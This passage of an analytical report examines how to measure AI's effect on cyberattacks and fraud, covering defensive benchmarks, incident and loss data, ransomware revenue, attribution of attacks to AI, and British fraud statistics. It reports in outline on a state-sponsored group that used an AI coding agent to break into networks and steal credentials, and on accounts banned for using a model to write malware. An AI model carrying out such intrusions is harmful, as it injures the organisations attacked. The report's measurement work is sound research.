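Martin recounts an argument by Chismon of the NCSC that attackers get a clear signal of success and defenders often don't. This helps explain the shortage of defensive tests. A computer can check whether a model retrieved a flag and repeat the exercise thousands of times, but it can't easily check whether a firewall change is the reason no attack happened, or whether the change broke something a business needs.

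A detection test needs to measure at least two rates, the share of malicious events flagged and the share of harmless events flagged. Suppose a tool flags 99% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 events, of which 10 are malicious, it will flag about 10 real attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A security team could find the tool useless despite its 99% detection rate.

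Even successful defensive work may not yield a success rate. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. But nobody knows how many mistakes remained, so the share they found can't be calculated.

Some newer tests have known answers. SecurityBrief reports on one by the security company Simbian that uses real telemetry and records the cost of each detection. In that test, leading models fell well short of working as defenders on their own. Simbian competes in the AI-led security market, so it benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate.

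Paired tests compare attack and defense more fairly because they score both on the same flaws. BountyBench (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws that companies had paid rewards for, taken from 25 real software systems. In separate tasks, models have to find a flaw, exploit a given flaw, or repair a given flaw without breaking the software. With up to three attempts, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model succeeded on 12.5% of the finding tasks, 47.5% of the exploiting tasks and 90% of the repair tasks.

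These results don't mean that defenders were ahead. Both sides first have to find the flaw, which was the hardest task. An attacker then needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to get the repair installed on every affected machine, which takes organizations weeks. The o3 model is also long outdated, but repeating such a test with each new generation of models would show whether they were improving faster at exploiting flaws or at repairing them.

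### From the laboratory to a real network

A real intruder has to complete several stages, and a test often measures only one. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into a company's network, a 60% chance of then taking it over, and a 20% chance of avoiding detection long enough to finish. The overall success rate is 1.2%. The Last Ones measures only the takeover stage. If a better model raised the success rate there to 100%, the overall rate would rise only to 2%, unless the model also got better at the other stages.

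In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues found very few good tests of several other stages, including delivering an attack and controlling the compromised machines afterward. They expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, but their review predates both Mythos and the simulated networks with stronger security.

Success rates in controlled tests can understate what a model is capable of, because researchers limit the budget and use simple supporting software. They can also overstate how often real attacks would succeed, because most test networks lack defenders. These rates are most useful for showing what a model can do under particular conditions. AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but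 couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

A success rate also can't be used to predict how many attacks will happen, since that depends on who tries and how often. GPT-5.5 was about as capable as an early version of Mythos Preview on several tests, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5's public release did not lead to a cyber catastrophe.

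## Are cyberattacks and their losses rising, and how much is due to AI?

Organizations and journalists now report more than six times as many cyber incidents as in 2008, and the typical loss has grown too. Ransomware and laws that force organizations to disclose breaches explain much of that growth. AI has helped some attackers, but no public data show how many extra attacks or losses it has caused.

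### Where the counts come from

Nobody sees every attack, so researchers count the records that attacks leave behind. Each kind of record misses different cases.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reporting duties | Breaches that a law obliges organizations to disclose | Attacks outside the law's scope, and breaches nobody noticed |
| Insurance claims | Losses that insured firms claimed | Uninsured firms, losses below the deductible, harm the policy doesn't cover |
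| Leak sites, where ransomware gangs name their victims | Victims the gangs chose to name | Victims who paid quickly (and some of the claims are false) |
| Surveys | Breaches that respondents noticed and will admit to | Unnoticed breaches, and firms that didn't answer |
| Public breach records, compiled from news, lawsuits and company filings | Incidents that became public | Quiet or minor cases, and recent ones that haven't surfaced yet |

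A new disclosure law can raise the number of known incidents even if the number of attacks stays the same. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the cyber-risk research firm Cyentia Institute, found that the median loss from accidental disclosures and insider misuse fell from about $150,000 in 2008 to $6,900 in 2024. Cyentia suspects the median fell because new rules brought many minor cases into the public record.

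Surveys can produce very different numbers from counts of publicly recorded incidents. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Business Impact Report*, 81% of small US businesses said they had suffered a security or data breach in the past year. Cyentia, which counts only incidents that reached the public record, estimates that a typical firm has a 9.3% chance of a significant incident in a year. A business owner answering a survey may count a single hijacked email account as a breach, and the 81% also depends on who chose to answer.

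New disclosure laws and boastful gangs don't inflate the results of official surveys with a random sample, the best known of which is the UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey. But businesses can still report only the breaches they noticed. Many probably notice little, since only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year, according to UK government figures cited by Murphy and Stone.

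Random-sample surveys also measure rare events poorly. If 1% of businesses suffer a ransomware attack in a year, a survey of 2,000 businesses will find about 20 victims, but it could find 12 or 28 by chance. If ransomware became 50% more common, the next survey would find about 30, too small a rise to rule out chance. Surveys therefore track common nuisances such as phishing much better than the rare attacks that cause most of the damage.

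### More incidents, but among how many firms?

Cyentia's figures come from a commercial database, compiled from public sources, of more than 150,000 incidents. The number of incidents rose from about 450 per quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 per quarter in 2024. The growth came in two stages, with a plateau in the mid-2010s. Cyentia attributes the first stage to large data breaches and new disclosure laws, and the second, from about 2019, to ransomware and the pandemic.

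The apparent sharp drop in incidents in the last quarter of 2024 came from slow reporting. Cyentia checked it against data from Feedly, a company that uses AI to find attacks in current news, and Feedly had found more than 3,500 incidents in that quarter. But Feedly gathers its cases differently, so its count doesn't show that incidents rose above the earlier 3,000.

Incident counts should also be compared with the number of things that could be attacked. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. Reported US crashes that caused injury or damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the cars drove about 3.3 times as far, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

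Cyberattacks could be measured per firm, device or account connected to the internet, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. Cyentia's estimate of the yearly chance that a typical firm has an incident rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024, or 3.7-fold, while the number of incidents rose almost sevenfold. The risk per device may have fallen. If the average firm now has five times as many connected devices as in 2008, for example, the risk per device has fallen by about a quarter.

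The trend in a firm's odds of an incident also depends on its size. According to the Cyentia Institute, the chance of an incident has more than doubled since 2008 for firms with revenue below $100 million. For firms with revenue above $100 billion, it has fallen by a third according to the study's main text, or by half according to its summary. These largest firms are still far more likely than small firms to have an incident, since they own more systems and attract more attackers.

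Cyentia's data don't show why the odds diverged. Criminals may have shifted to attacking many easy targets, or large companies' security spending may have worked. The insurer Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) also finds that large insured companies have become more resilient. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, finds that mid-size firms are attractive targets but seem less likely to have defenses that match their risk.

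The divergence between small and large firms' odds in Cyentia's data fits Murphy and Stone's prediction that AI will expose badly defended firms first, but it began long before criminals had generative AI. There would be better evidence for an AI effect if small firms' odds rose faster after 2023 than before, and faster than large firms' odds.

### What an incident costs

The typical loss has grown across sources, but estimates of its size differ widely. Cyentia's median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses about 70,000 US insurance claims, of which about 38,000 led to a payment. Its median rose from roughly $60,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024. Prices rose 23% over those years, so the real increase was a little under 50%.

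Cyentia's median for 2024 is thus about 26 times Verizon's. Loss amounts tend to become public through lawsuits and stock-market filings, which small firms with small losses rarely face. Insurance claims include many of those firms. Verizon calls its figures a floor because they leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation. It also excludes claims that paid nothing, and it leaves 2025 out of its yearly comparison because 60% of that year's claims were still open.

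Some losses have shrunk. Cyentia found that the 90th percentile loss from system intrusions, which only one case in ten exceeds, dropped from $221 million to $7.4 million. The median loss in retail fell by 98%, possibly because chip cards limited what thieves could steal. But over the same period, the median ransomware loss rose about twentyfold, to $3.2 million.

Medians are also a poor guide to total harm, because a few huge cases account for most of it. Among the losses that Cyentia recorded for 2015–2024, the median was $603,000 and the mean $14 million. At those figures, 1,000 incidents would cost about $14 billion in total, and the cheaper 500 would make up at most about $300 million of that, or roughly 2%.

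Insurance claims are just as lopsided. The company NetDiligence studied 10,402 claims and found that large companies made 2% of them but accounted for more than half of the costs (Carrier Management, 2025). The average large-company claim therefore cost at least 49 times as much as the average claim from a smaller firm.

Smaller firms can lose a larger share of their revenue. In Verizon's data, the worst 2.5% of cases at firms with revenue below $25 million cost more than 7% of annual revenue, while the corresponding figure for larger firms was no more than 2%.

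One event can greatly change a year's total losses. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 extreme events from 2015 to 2019. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, caused nearly 20% of the losses, about as much as the average year of extreme events. An attack in August 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and hurt businesses across Britain, according to Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). If AI raised ordinary losses by 10% in a year, the presence or absence of one such event would easily hide the increase.

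Analysts can track the worst attacks by counting other consequences. Healey and Jain found that no government or US state had declared an emergency over a cyberattack before 2015, and that such declarations have since become more frequent. Moody's, the credit rating agency, reports a growing number of companies whose credit suffered after an incident. Of the measures of harm Healey and Jain examined, only insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents were clearly falling.

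### More ransomware, less revenue

Ransomware gangs usually collect payment in cryptocurrency, and those transfers are public. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, adds up payments to addresses it has linked to the gangs. It found that their revenue fell 35% in 2024. Revenue fell another 8% in 2025, to roughly $820 million, while claimed attacks rose about 50%, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*.

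On those figures, the gangs earned about 39% less per claimed attack than the year before (0.92 / 1.5 ≈ 0.61), which looks like good news for defenders. TodayOnChain's *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks* reports that the share of ransoms that victims paid fell to a low of 28%, which Chainalysis attributes partly to better incident response.

Later revisions could erase the 8% decline. Chainalysis has already revised its 2024 total, to $892 million, and raising its 2025 total by about 9% would be enough. Bashir (2026) reports that the median payment rose 368%, to nearly five times the previous year's. The median can rise that much while the total falls if many small payments disappear.

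The 50% rise in attacks is even less certain, because counts of claimed attacks depend on what the gangs announce. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 firms each year and name only those that refuse to pay. If half pay, 500 names appear. If only 28% pay the next year, 720 names appear, so claimed attacks rise by 44% even though the number of actual attacks hasn't changed. Gangs also name firms they never broke into. Verizon lists this as one possible reason why 48% of ransomware insurance claims involved neither a ransom nor the cost of restoring data.

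Ransom revenue measures what attackers gain, which differs from what victims lose. Extortion payments fell from 25% of the losses in Verizon's insurance data in 2021 to 15% in 2024. Losses from business interruption rose from 21% of the total in 2023 to 32% in 2024. A hospital that refuses to pay and closes for two weeks adds nothing to Chainalysis's ransom total, but it may lose more than the ransom would have cost.

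Gangs could also keep attacking profitably with less revenue if AI reduces their costs. An attack that brings in 39% less money still returns more per dollar spent if it costs half as much to carry out. Chainalysis can trace what the gangs receive but not what they spend, so its figures alone can't show whether the cost of attacking has risen or fallen relative to the reward.

### How investigators link an attack to AI

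Most records of attacks don't include whether the attacker used AI. Researchers instead infer it from traces in code or text, accounts that AI companies have banned, and the judgment of investigators or victims.

Traces of AI use are the easiest evidence to collect. A malicious program may contain the explanatory comments that AI models tend to write, or it may contact a model while it runs. Mengesha and colleagues write that the share of malicious emails written by AI had doubled by late 2024. But attackers can delete such traces, and software that detects AI-written text makes mistakes. Traces also become less informative as AI use spreads. If most programmers use AI to write code, criminals will too, and traces of AI in their programs will show only that they work like other programmers.

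AI companies have better evidence because they can read what users asked their models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's requests to a standard catalog of attack techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage.

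The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 (67%) used the model to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Those 54 had an average score of 56, against 47 for all accounts. In the second half, requests for help with tasks inside a victim's network became somewhat more common, and requests to develop tools or write phishing messages became less common.

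Better detection could explain some of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 400 low-risk and 400 higher-risk users are active in each half-year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 200 of the low-risk users and 100 of the higher-risk users, so 33% of those it catches are higher-risk. If it gets better at spotting break-ins and catches 250 higher-risk users in the second half, while still catching 200 low-risk users, the share rises to 56%, even though the users behaved no differently. Anthropic also investigated and banned more accounts than these 832, which are the ones with enough detail to match to the catalog.

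Even a perfect count of banned accounts would be a poor measure of successful attacks. Guru and colleagues designed the score to flag worrying use early, so it can be high when there is no known victim. They state that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The data also cover only Anthropic's models, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer won't appear in any company's list of banned accounts for that use.

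Detailed logs can show what AI did in a particular case. In November 2025, Anthropic exposed a state-sponsored group that had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary hacking tools. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure organizations in several countries. The agent scanned the targets' systems, broke in through a web server, collected passwords and keys, and used them to reach other machines. People chose the targets and directed the final theft of data. This is strong evidence that AI did much of the work, but it doesn't show how many of the same targets the group could have broken into without AI, which is what the uplift depends on.

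Victims' and investigators' judgments of AI's role in attacks vary most of all. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's report, small businesses identified AI-powered attacks as a root cause in more than 40% of incidents. Sophos' investigators verified attackers' use of generative AI in only one of their 661 cases, which is surely an undercount. Few small businesses can establish how an attacker wrote an email, so the 40% mostly reflects what owners believe. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a 56% increase in "AI-driven attacks", which has the same weakness unless investigators can reliably identify such attacks.

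Public databases of AI incidents add further uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to be included. Somebody must detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record the case and disclose it, and then the database must pick up the report and judge it within scope. If half of all cases pass each filter, fewer than 2% end up in the database. Raising each pass rate from 50% to 60% would triple the number of recorded cases, which would look like a surge even if the true number had not changed.

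### A trend that researchers declined to classify

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms but concluded that the public evidence was inadequate. Their method compares the estimated changes in harm and in exposure to it. If harm grows faster, each exposure has become more dangerous. If either estimate is too uncertain, the analyst must call the trend unclassifiable.

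They asked how many financial organizations with at least 1,000 employees suffered a data breach from an AI-enabled attack in the year to October 2024 and in the year to October 2025. A search of one public database of AI incidents found one matching case in the first year and two in the second. Another database had three in the first year and four in the second. These counts are far too small to show a trend.

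They then turned to Verizon's annual breach reports, which gave contradictory answers.

| Confirmed breaches in finance and insurance | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All organizations | 927 | 1,300 |
| Large organizations | 117 | 50 |
| Organizations of unknown size | 648 | 892 |

Breaches in the whole sector rose by 40%, while breaches at large organizations fell from 117 to 50. That drop is too large to be chance if the same kinds of organizations reported in both years. But the companies and agencies that supply Verizon with data change from year to year, and Mengesha and colleagues think this explains much of the drop. There were also about 18 times as many breaches at organizations of unknown size as at those known to be large, so if a few percent of the unknown cases were at large organizations, the count of 50 would be far too low.

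Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, the most the company has ever analyzed, up from 12,195 the year before. Because the changing set of contributors affects this count too, the increase doesn't mean breaches nearly doubled worldwide.

Exposure, the number of attacks on these firms including failed ones, was even harder to estimate because nobody counts the failed ones. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 1,500 to 2,500 such firms exist worldwide, but that number hardly changes in a year, while the number of attacks on each firm could change a great deal.

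Mengesha and colleagues also had no data on which breaches involved AI, so they assumed that practically every sophisticated attack on the sector now does. That assumption reduces the question to whether breaches in general are rising. It also leaves no attacks without AI for comparison, so a rising trend would not have shown what AI contributed. They suggest that financial regulators, which receive breach reports directly, may have enough data to do better.

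### Record patching without a wave of attacks

Martin's September 2026 observation that patches had reached record rates without a comparable rise in attacks is weaker evidence than it has seemed. Martin gives no figures or source for it. The article also appeared about three months after the Five Eyes warning, and how much anyone could have seen by then depends on the kind of attack. Ransomware gangs soon announce themselves, so a large wave of ransomware in July would probably have been visible by late September. But spies in Mandiant's cases stayed hidden for a median of 122 days, so many who broke in that July would still have been undetected.

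If attacks really did not surge, there are several possible reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Defenders are ahead | Attackers try more often but succeed in a smaller share of attempts, and firms that patch late suffer more than firms that patch early |
| Attackers have been slow to adopt AI | Attempts stay flat for now and rise as the tools spread |
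| Attackers don't need new flaws | Attempts on newly patched flaws stay flat, and intruders keep using stolen passwords |
| Reports arrive late | Counts for the summer of 2026 keep growing through 2027, by more than earlier summers' counts did |
| Attacks go unnoticed | Investigators later find long intrusions that began in 2026 |

Some evidence suggests that defenders are ahead. Cyber insurer Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) attributes 7% of losses in the first half of 2026 to known vulnerabilities, down from 25% in the second half of 2024. If AI were letting criminals exploit published flaws faster than firms could patch them, that share should have risen. But a single insurer's loss shares swing widely. Cybersecurity Dive notes that supplier breaches caused 34% of Resilience's losses in the first half of 2025 and 2.3% a year later. The figures also stop in June, just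 as the record patching was starting.

Slow adoption fits the evidence from banned accounts, where few users asked for help inside a victim's network. It also fits the shortage of skilled attackers that Murphy and Stone describe. A tool that finds flaws only partly relieves that shortage, because a gang still needs people to move through the network, negotiate and launder the money until AI can also do those jobs reliably.

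Criminals may also have little need for more software flaws. According to the Cyentia Institute, intruders used legitimate accounts, often with stolen passwords, in 43% to 60% of incidents over the past decade, more than any other method. But attacks on public-facing applications, where software flaws matter most, grew from under 10% to as much as 38% of incidents.

Late reporting is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can compare how many incidents were known the same number of months after each period. Suppose they knew of 1,600 incidents from the summer of 2025 by that December, and 2,000 from the summer of 2026 by the following December. On that comparison, incidents rose by 25%. If late reports had meanwhile raised the 2025 total to 3,000, comparing the totals known in December 2026 would show a fall of a third instead.

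To learn whether defenders are ahead or attackers have been slow to change, researchers need to count attempted attacks, including failed ones. They can use honeypots, which are decoy computers that exist only to record attacks. If attacks on the decoys rose but successful break-ins elsewhere did not, that would suggest that defenses are stopping the additional attacks. If neither rose, that would suggest that attackers haven't yet changed their behavior.

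Unnoticed attacks are the hardest to rule out. Security teams would have to search a random sample of networks for intruders every year, using the same methods each time. Investigators who arrive only after an alarm can't measure how many attacks go unnoticed, however many cases they handle.

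## Are fraudsters or banks gaining ground?

British banks stopped a larger share of unauthorized fraud in 2025 than in any of the previous nine years, but criminals still took more money overall because they tricked more customers into sending it themselves. British losses rose again in the first half of 2026, while Singapore's scam losses fell. AI has probably made some scams cheaper to run, but no public data show how much of the loss it causes.

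Fraud leaves better records than hacking because banks log the payments. But the logs don't show which payments were fraudulent. Banks usually learn that from customers, and 38% of fraud victims tell neither their bank nor any authority, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026).

### What the 70% stop rate measures

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) has the most complete British figures. UK Finance, the trade association for banks and payment firms, wants technology and phone companies to share the cost of fraud.

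| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized fraud that banks stopped | £1,510m | £1,681m | +11% |
| Unauthorized fraud losses | £744m | £703m | −5% |
| Authorized payment fraud losses | £484m | £576m | +19% |
| Unauthorized cases | 3.44 million | 3.81 million | +11% |
| Authorized cases | 231,000 | 248,000 | +7% |

The stop rate for unauthorized fraud is the money that banks stopped, divided by everything that criminals tried to take:

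stop rate = stopped / (stopped + lost)

For 2025 this gives 1,681 / (1,681 + 703), or about 70%, up from 67% in 2024. The figure ranged from 62% to 69% between 2016 and 2024.

The denominator of the stop rate includes only what banks recognized as fraud, so the rate depends on how they count. Suppose a bank adds up every payment it declines. A criminal who fails to make five £500 payments with a stolen card, then succeeds with another card, adds £2,500 to the money stopped and £500 to the money lost. The stop rate is 83%, but the criminal still has the £500. A genuine purchase that the bank blocked by mistake could also count as stopped fraud if the customer paid another way.

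Fake checks for large sums can also raise the stop rate. In 2019, checks made up 30% of the money banks reported stopping, and without them the rate would have been 62% instead of 69%. But checks don't explain the recent improvement, because the rate without them still rose from 66% to 69% in 2025.

The rate also measures money rather than victims. Banks stopped a larger share of the money in 2025, but the number of successful unauthorized frauds rose by 11%.

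### From breaking in to talking people round

The stop rate leaves out authorized payment fraud. UK Finance publishes no total for the scams of this kind that banks prevented. It reports only the £58.8 million that branch staff helped to save by calling the police.

A stop rate that leaves out scams can hide growing losses. Suppose criminals try to take £100 million by misusing cards and accounts, and banks stop £70 million. The next year, criminals again try to take £100 million, but £20 million of that is through scams, all of which succeed. Banks stop £56 million of the £80 million attempted through cards and accounts. The stop rate is still 70%, but losses have risen from £30 million to £44 million.

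Scams have changed in a similar way. In some, the victim means to pay a real person or organization, such as a lawyer handling a house purchase, but a criminal supplies false account details. In others, the victim pays the person they intended to pay, but that person is a crook selling a fake investment or a car that doesn't exist.

| Authorized fraud losses | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
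| Criminal diverts a payment meant for someone genuine | £220m | £160m | £139m |
| Victim pays a dishonest seller, lover or investment promoter | £201m | £324m | £437m |

Banks have better tools against diverted payments. They can check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the account, and they can warn the customer that a real bank would never ask for a transfer to a "safe account". Neither helps much when the name matches and the customer trusts the person behind it. Investment scams also often begin with small payments that look normal.

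Deception has spread into unauthorized fraud too. Criminals trick people into revealing the one-time passcodes that protect their cards, then use the codes to shop online or to add the card to a phone. These payments count as unauthorized because the victim never agreed to them, so figures for authorized fraud understate the shift toward deceiving people.

In UK Finance's press release, Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that helped to produce the annual report, describes a move "from hacking systems to manipulating people". The 2025 figures fit that description only partly. Losses from unauthorized fraud fell by £41 million while losses from authorized fraud rose by £92 million, but attempted unauthorized fraud (the money stopped plus the money lost) rose by 6%. Criminals seem to have added scams without giving up unauthorized fraud.

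The first half of 2026 looks more like a shift from unauthorized to authorized fraud. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorized losses rose 22% on a year earlier, to £316 million, while unauthorized losses fell 2%, to £343.5 million. Banks stopped £810.5 million of unauthorized fraud, down from the £870 million UK Finance reported a year earlier, so the value of attempted unauthorized fraud fell by about 5%. The share that banks stopped fell by about one percentage point, to 70%.

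The 22% rise in authorized losses came in the second half of 2025, and losses then leveled off. The percentages imply losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025 and £317 million in the second, compared with £316 million in early 2026. The number of cases in early 2026 was also level with the previous six months.

### Changes in reporting

Part of the rise may come from more victims reporting fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorized fraud on domestic transfers, up to £85,000. UK Finance says banks repaid 89% of the losses covered by the rules in the first 15 months. A customer who would once have accepted the loss of £150 on a fake pair of sneakers now has a reason to report it.

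A modest increase in reporting could produce a large rise in recorded fraud. If British victims used to report fraud as often as Irish ones, 62% of the time, and now report it 75% of the time, recorded cases would have risen by 21% without any additional fraud.

More reporting probably explains some of the British rise in authorized fraud in 2025, but not most of it. If it were the main cause, most of the new cases would probably be small, since people who lose their savings already had good reason to complain. But the average authorized loss rose that year from about £2,090 to £2,320. Authorized fraud also grew by about half in Ireland, where the British refund rules don't apply. More reporting could explain more of the British rise in early 2026, when cases grew by 25% and the average loss fell slightly.

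The refund rules may also have shifted fraud toward transfers abroad. The rules don't cover those transfers, so banks have less to lose on them. The number of international payments in authorized fraud doubled in 2025, and their value rose 40%, compared with 20% for ordinary domestic transfers.

Recorded fraud lags behind actual fraud as well. UK Finance logs a scam when the bank confirms it, and victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realize what happened. Because of this detection lag, some of the record losses of 2025 come from scams that began much earlier. UK Finance doesn't think the lag accounts for the whole increase.

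Later corrections can change the trend. UK Finance first reported that authorized fraud fell in 2024, with 20% fewer cases and 2% lower losses. It attributed the drop in cases to better detection technology and growing public awareness, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures as evidence that real-time detection works. But in UK Finance's 2026 report, losses in 2024 are 5% higher than in 2023 and the number of cases is almost the same, so the drop credited to better detection has almost disappeared. The figures for 2025 could change too.

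Fraud counts from different organizations can also move in opposite directions. In the first half of 2026, the number of unauthorized cases in UK Finance's data fell by 17%. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that over the same months, organizations filed more than 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database, run by the anti-fraud body Cifas, which was a record for a first half-year. UK Finance counts a case only if money was lost, and it counts each card or account separately, so one person with two stolen cards counts as two cases. The rise in Cifas's data came mainly from identity fraud and account takeovers, which can do harm before any bank loses money.

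### Fraud per payment

People make more payments every year, so the same amount of fraud can mean a smaller risk. UK Finance corrects for this by dividing card fraud by card spending.

| Card fraud | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | £618m | £595m | −4% |
| Losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p | −32% |
| Cases | 1.82 million | 3.78 million | +107% |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 | −54% |

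Card fraud per pound spent has fallen by about a third since 2016, but criminals now defraud twice as many cards for nearly the same amount of money. If each card takes them as much work as before, their return on effort has halved and banks have gained ground. If automation has cut the work per card by more than half, criminals are better off than in 2016. UK Finance's data don't include how much work criminals do, so they don't show which has happened.

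In Ireland, about one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. The number of fraudulent payments barely rose in 2025, but their total value rose 27%, to €179 million, because the average fraudulent payment was about a quarter larger. Measuring only the share of payments that are fraudulent would miss this increase. The Central Bank of Ireland also found that authorized fraud grew from 35% to 45% of the total value of fraud (or 42%, based on the euro amounts it gives), the same shift as in Britain.

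The dilution effect can also distort fraud rates counted per payment, because a tap for a cup of coffee counts as much as a house deposit. If people start paying for coffee by phone, the fraud rate falls even though their bank transfers are no safer.

Neither rate includes victims who told nobody. Crime surveys can reach them by asking a random sample of people whether anyone has defrauded them, as the Crime Survey for England and Wales does. This works well for card fraud, which is common, but poorly for authorized fraud, which is rarer. Surveys also track ransomware poorly. UK Finance counts about one case of authorized fraud for every 220 British adults. Even if the true number is twice that, a survey of 10,000 adults could easily miss a 20% rise.

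Scam losses in Singapore fell to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026 from more than S$500 million a year earlier, a drop of at least 18%, according to Chua (2026), in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*. About eight in ten victims handed over the money themselves, so most cases there involved deception, the problem that is growing in Britain. Chua mentions efforts that have reduced the number of cases, but the totals don't show which of them worked, or how much of the drop came from a few very large scams that didn't recur. Still, criminals in Singapore had access to the same AI tools as criminals in Britain, which counts against the idea that AI makes rising losses unavoidable.

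### How much of the loss involves AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the American public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. For the first time, the report has a category for AI, with 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3%).

A complaint belongs in this category if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The category therefore counts mentions of AI, so it can include cases where AI wasn't used and miss cases where it was.

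Victims often can't tell that a criminal used AI, because a well-written email gives them no reason to suspect it. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money. AI is well suited to writing such messages, and in a small trial its phishing emails drew as many clicks as those of human experts. Yet only 135 of 24,768 complaints about this crime, or 0.5%, mention AI.

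Other complaints may mention AI even though the criminal never used it. Investment scams account for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI losses, and a fake fund that promises profits from an "AI trading program" would fit the definition even if people wrote every message. Victims may also mistake a skilled human impersonator on the phone for an AI-generated voice.

A count of complaints that mention AI can include many false reports and also miss many real cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 complaints mention AI, and the criminals really used it in 20 of those. If they also used it in 280 other cases where the victim noticed nothing, the true number is 300, six times the count of 50. If they used it unnoticed in only 5 others, the true number is 25, half the count.

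The FBI notes that AI-related investment losses, at $632 million, are a small part of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, and concludes that many victims don't realize how much AI is involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because it would look the same if most of these scams involved no AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* makes the opposite mistake by describing the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud.

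Average losses are misleading too. Victims whose complaints mention AI lost about $40,000 on average, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. But investment scams, which cause very large losses, make up 19% of the complaints that mention AI, compared with 7% of all complaints. A rough calculation suggests that this larger share accounts for two thirds of the gap. Among investment complaints alone, those that mention AI involve losses 22% above the average.

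The category covers only one year, so it has no trend yet. It will probably grow in 2026 even if criminals don't change their methods, because people now talk about AI more. Victims aged 60 and over seem to mention AI less, in 1.6% of their complaints compared with 2.4% of the rest. Criminals may use AI less on older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

Britain has no equivalent count of scams that used AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* links the 2025 rise in authorized fraud to AI and cites UK Finance, whose annual report gives no figure for AI's share. Even a complete count wouldn't measure how much fraud AI adds, since some of the victims would have paid if the scammers hadn't used it.

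### Cloned voices and faces

AI can imitate a particular person's voice or face, and in the best-known cases the victims did not notice. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong sent millions to criminals after a video call with fake versions of senior colleagues. Jagtiani and colleagues put the loss at HK$25 million, or $3.2 million, but the CNN headline they cite gives $25 million. In an earlier case, a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates approved a $35 million transfer after hearing the cloned voice of an executive the manager had spoken to before.

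These cases don't show how often people are fooled, because failed frauds rarely make the news. If 500 employees hung up on a deepfake of their boss for every one who paid, the public record would look much as it does now. Neither UK Finance nor the FBI publishes the number of attempts with cloned voices or faces, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from their data.

Losses give indirect evidence, which so far doesn't suggest an epidemic. Criminals who pose as a company's chief executive should benefit most from cloning, but British losses to that scam fell 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million, and cases fell from 277 to 197. Scams by criminals posing as the police or a bank also fell to their lowest recorded level. In the United States, victims reported just over $5 million in losses to calls that imitate a relative in distress. These totals can change quickly, because one theft on the scale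 of the Hong Kong case would be more than three times Britain's annual loss to fake chief executives.

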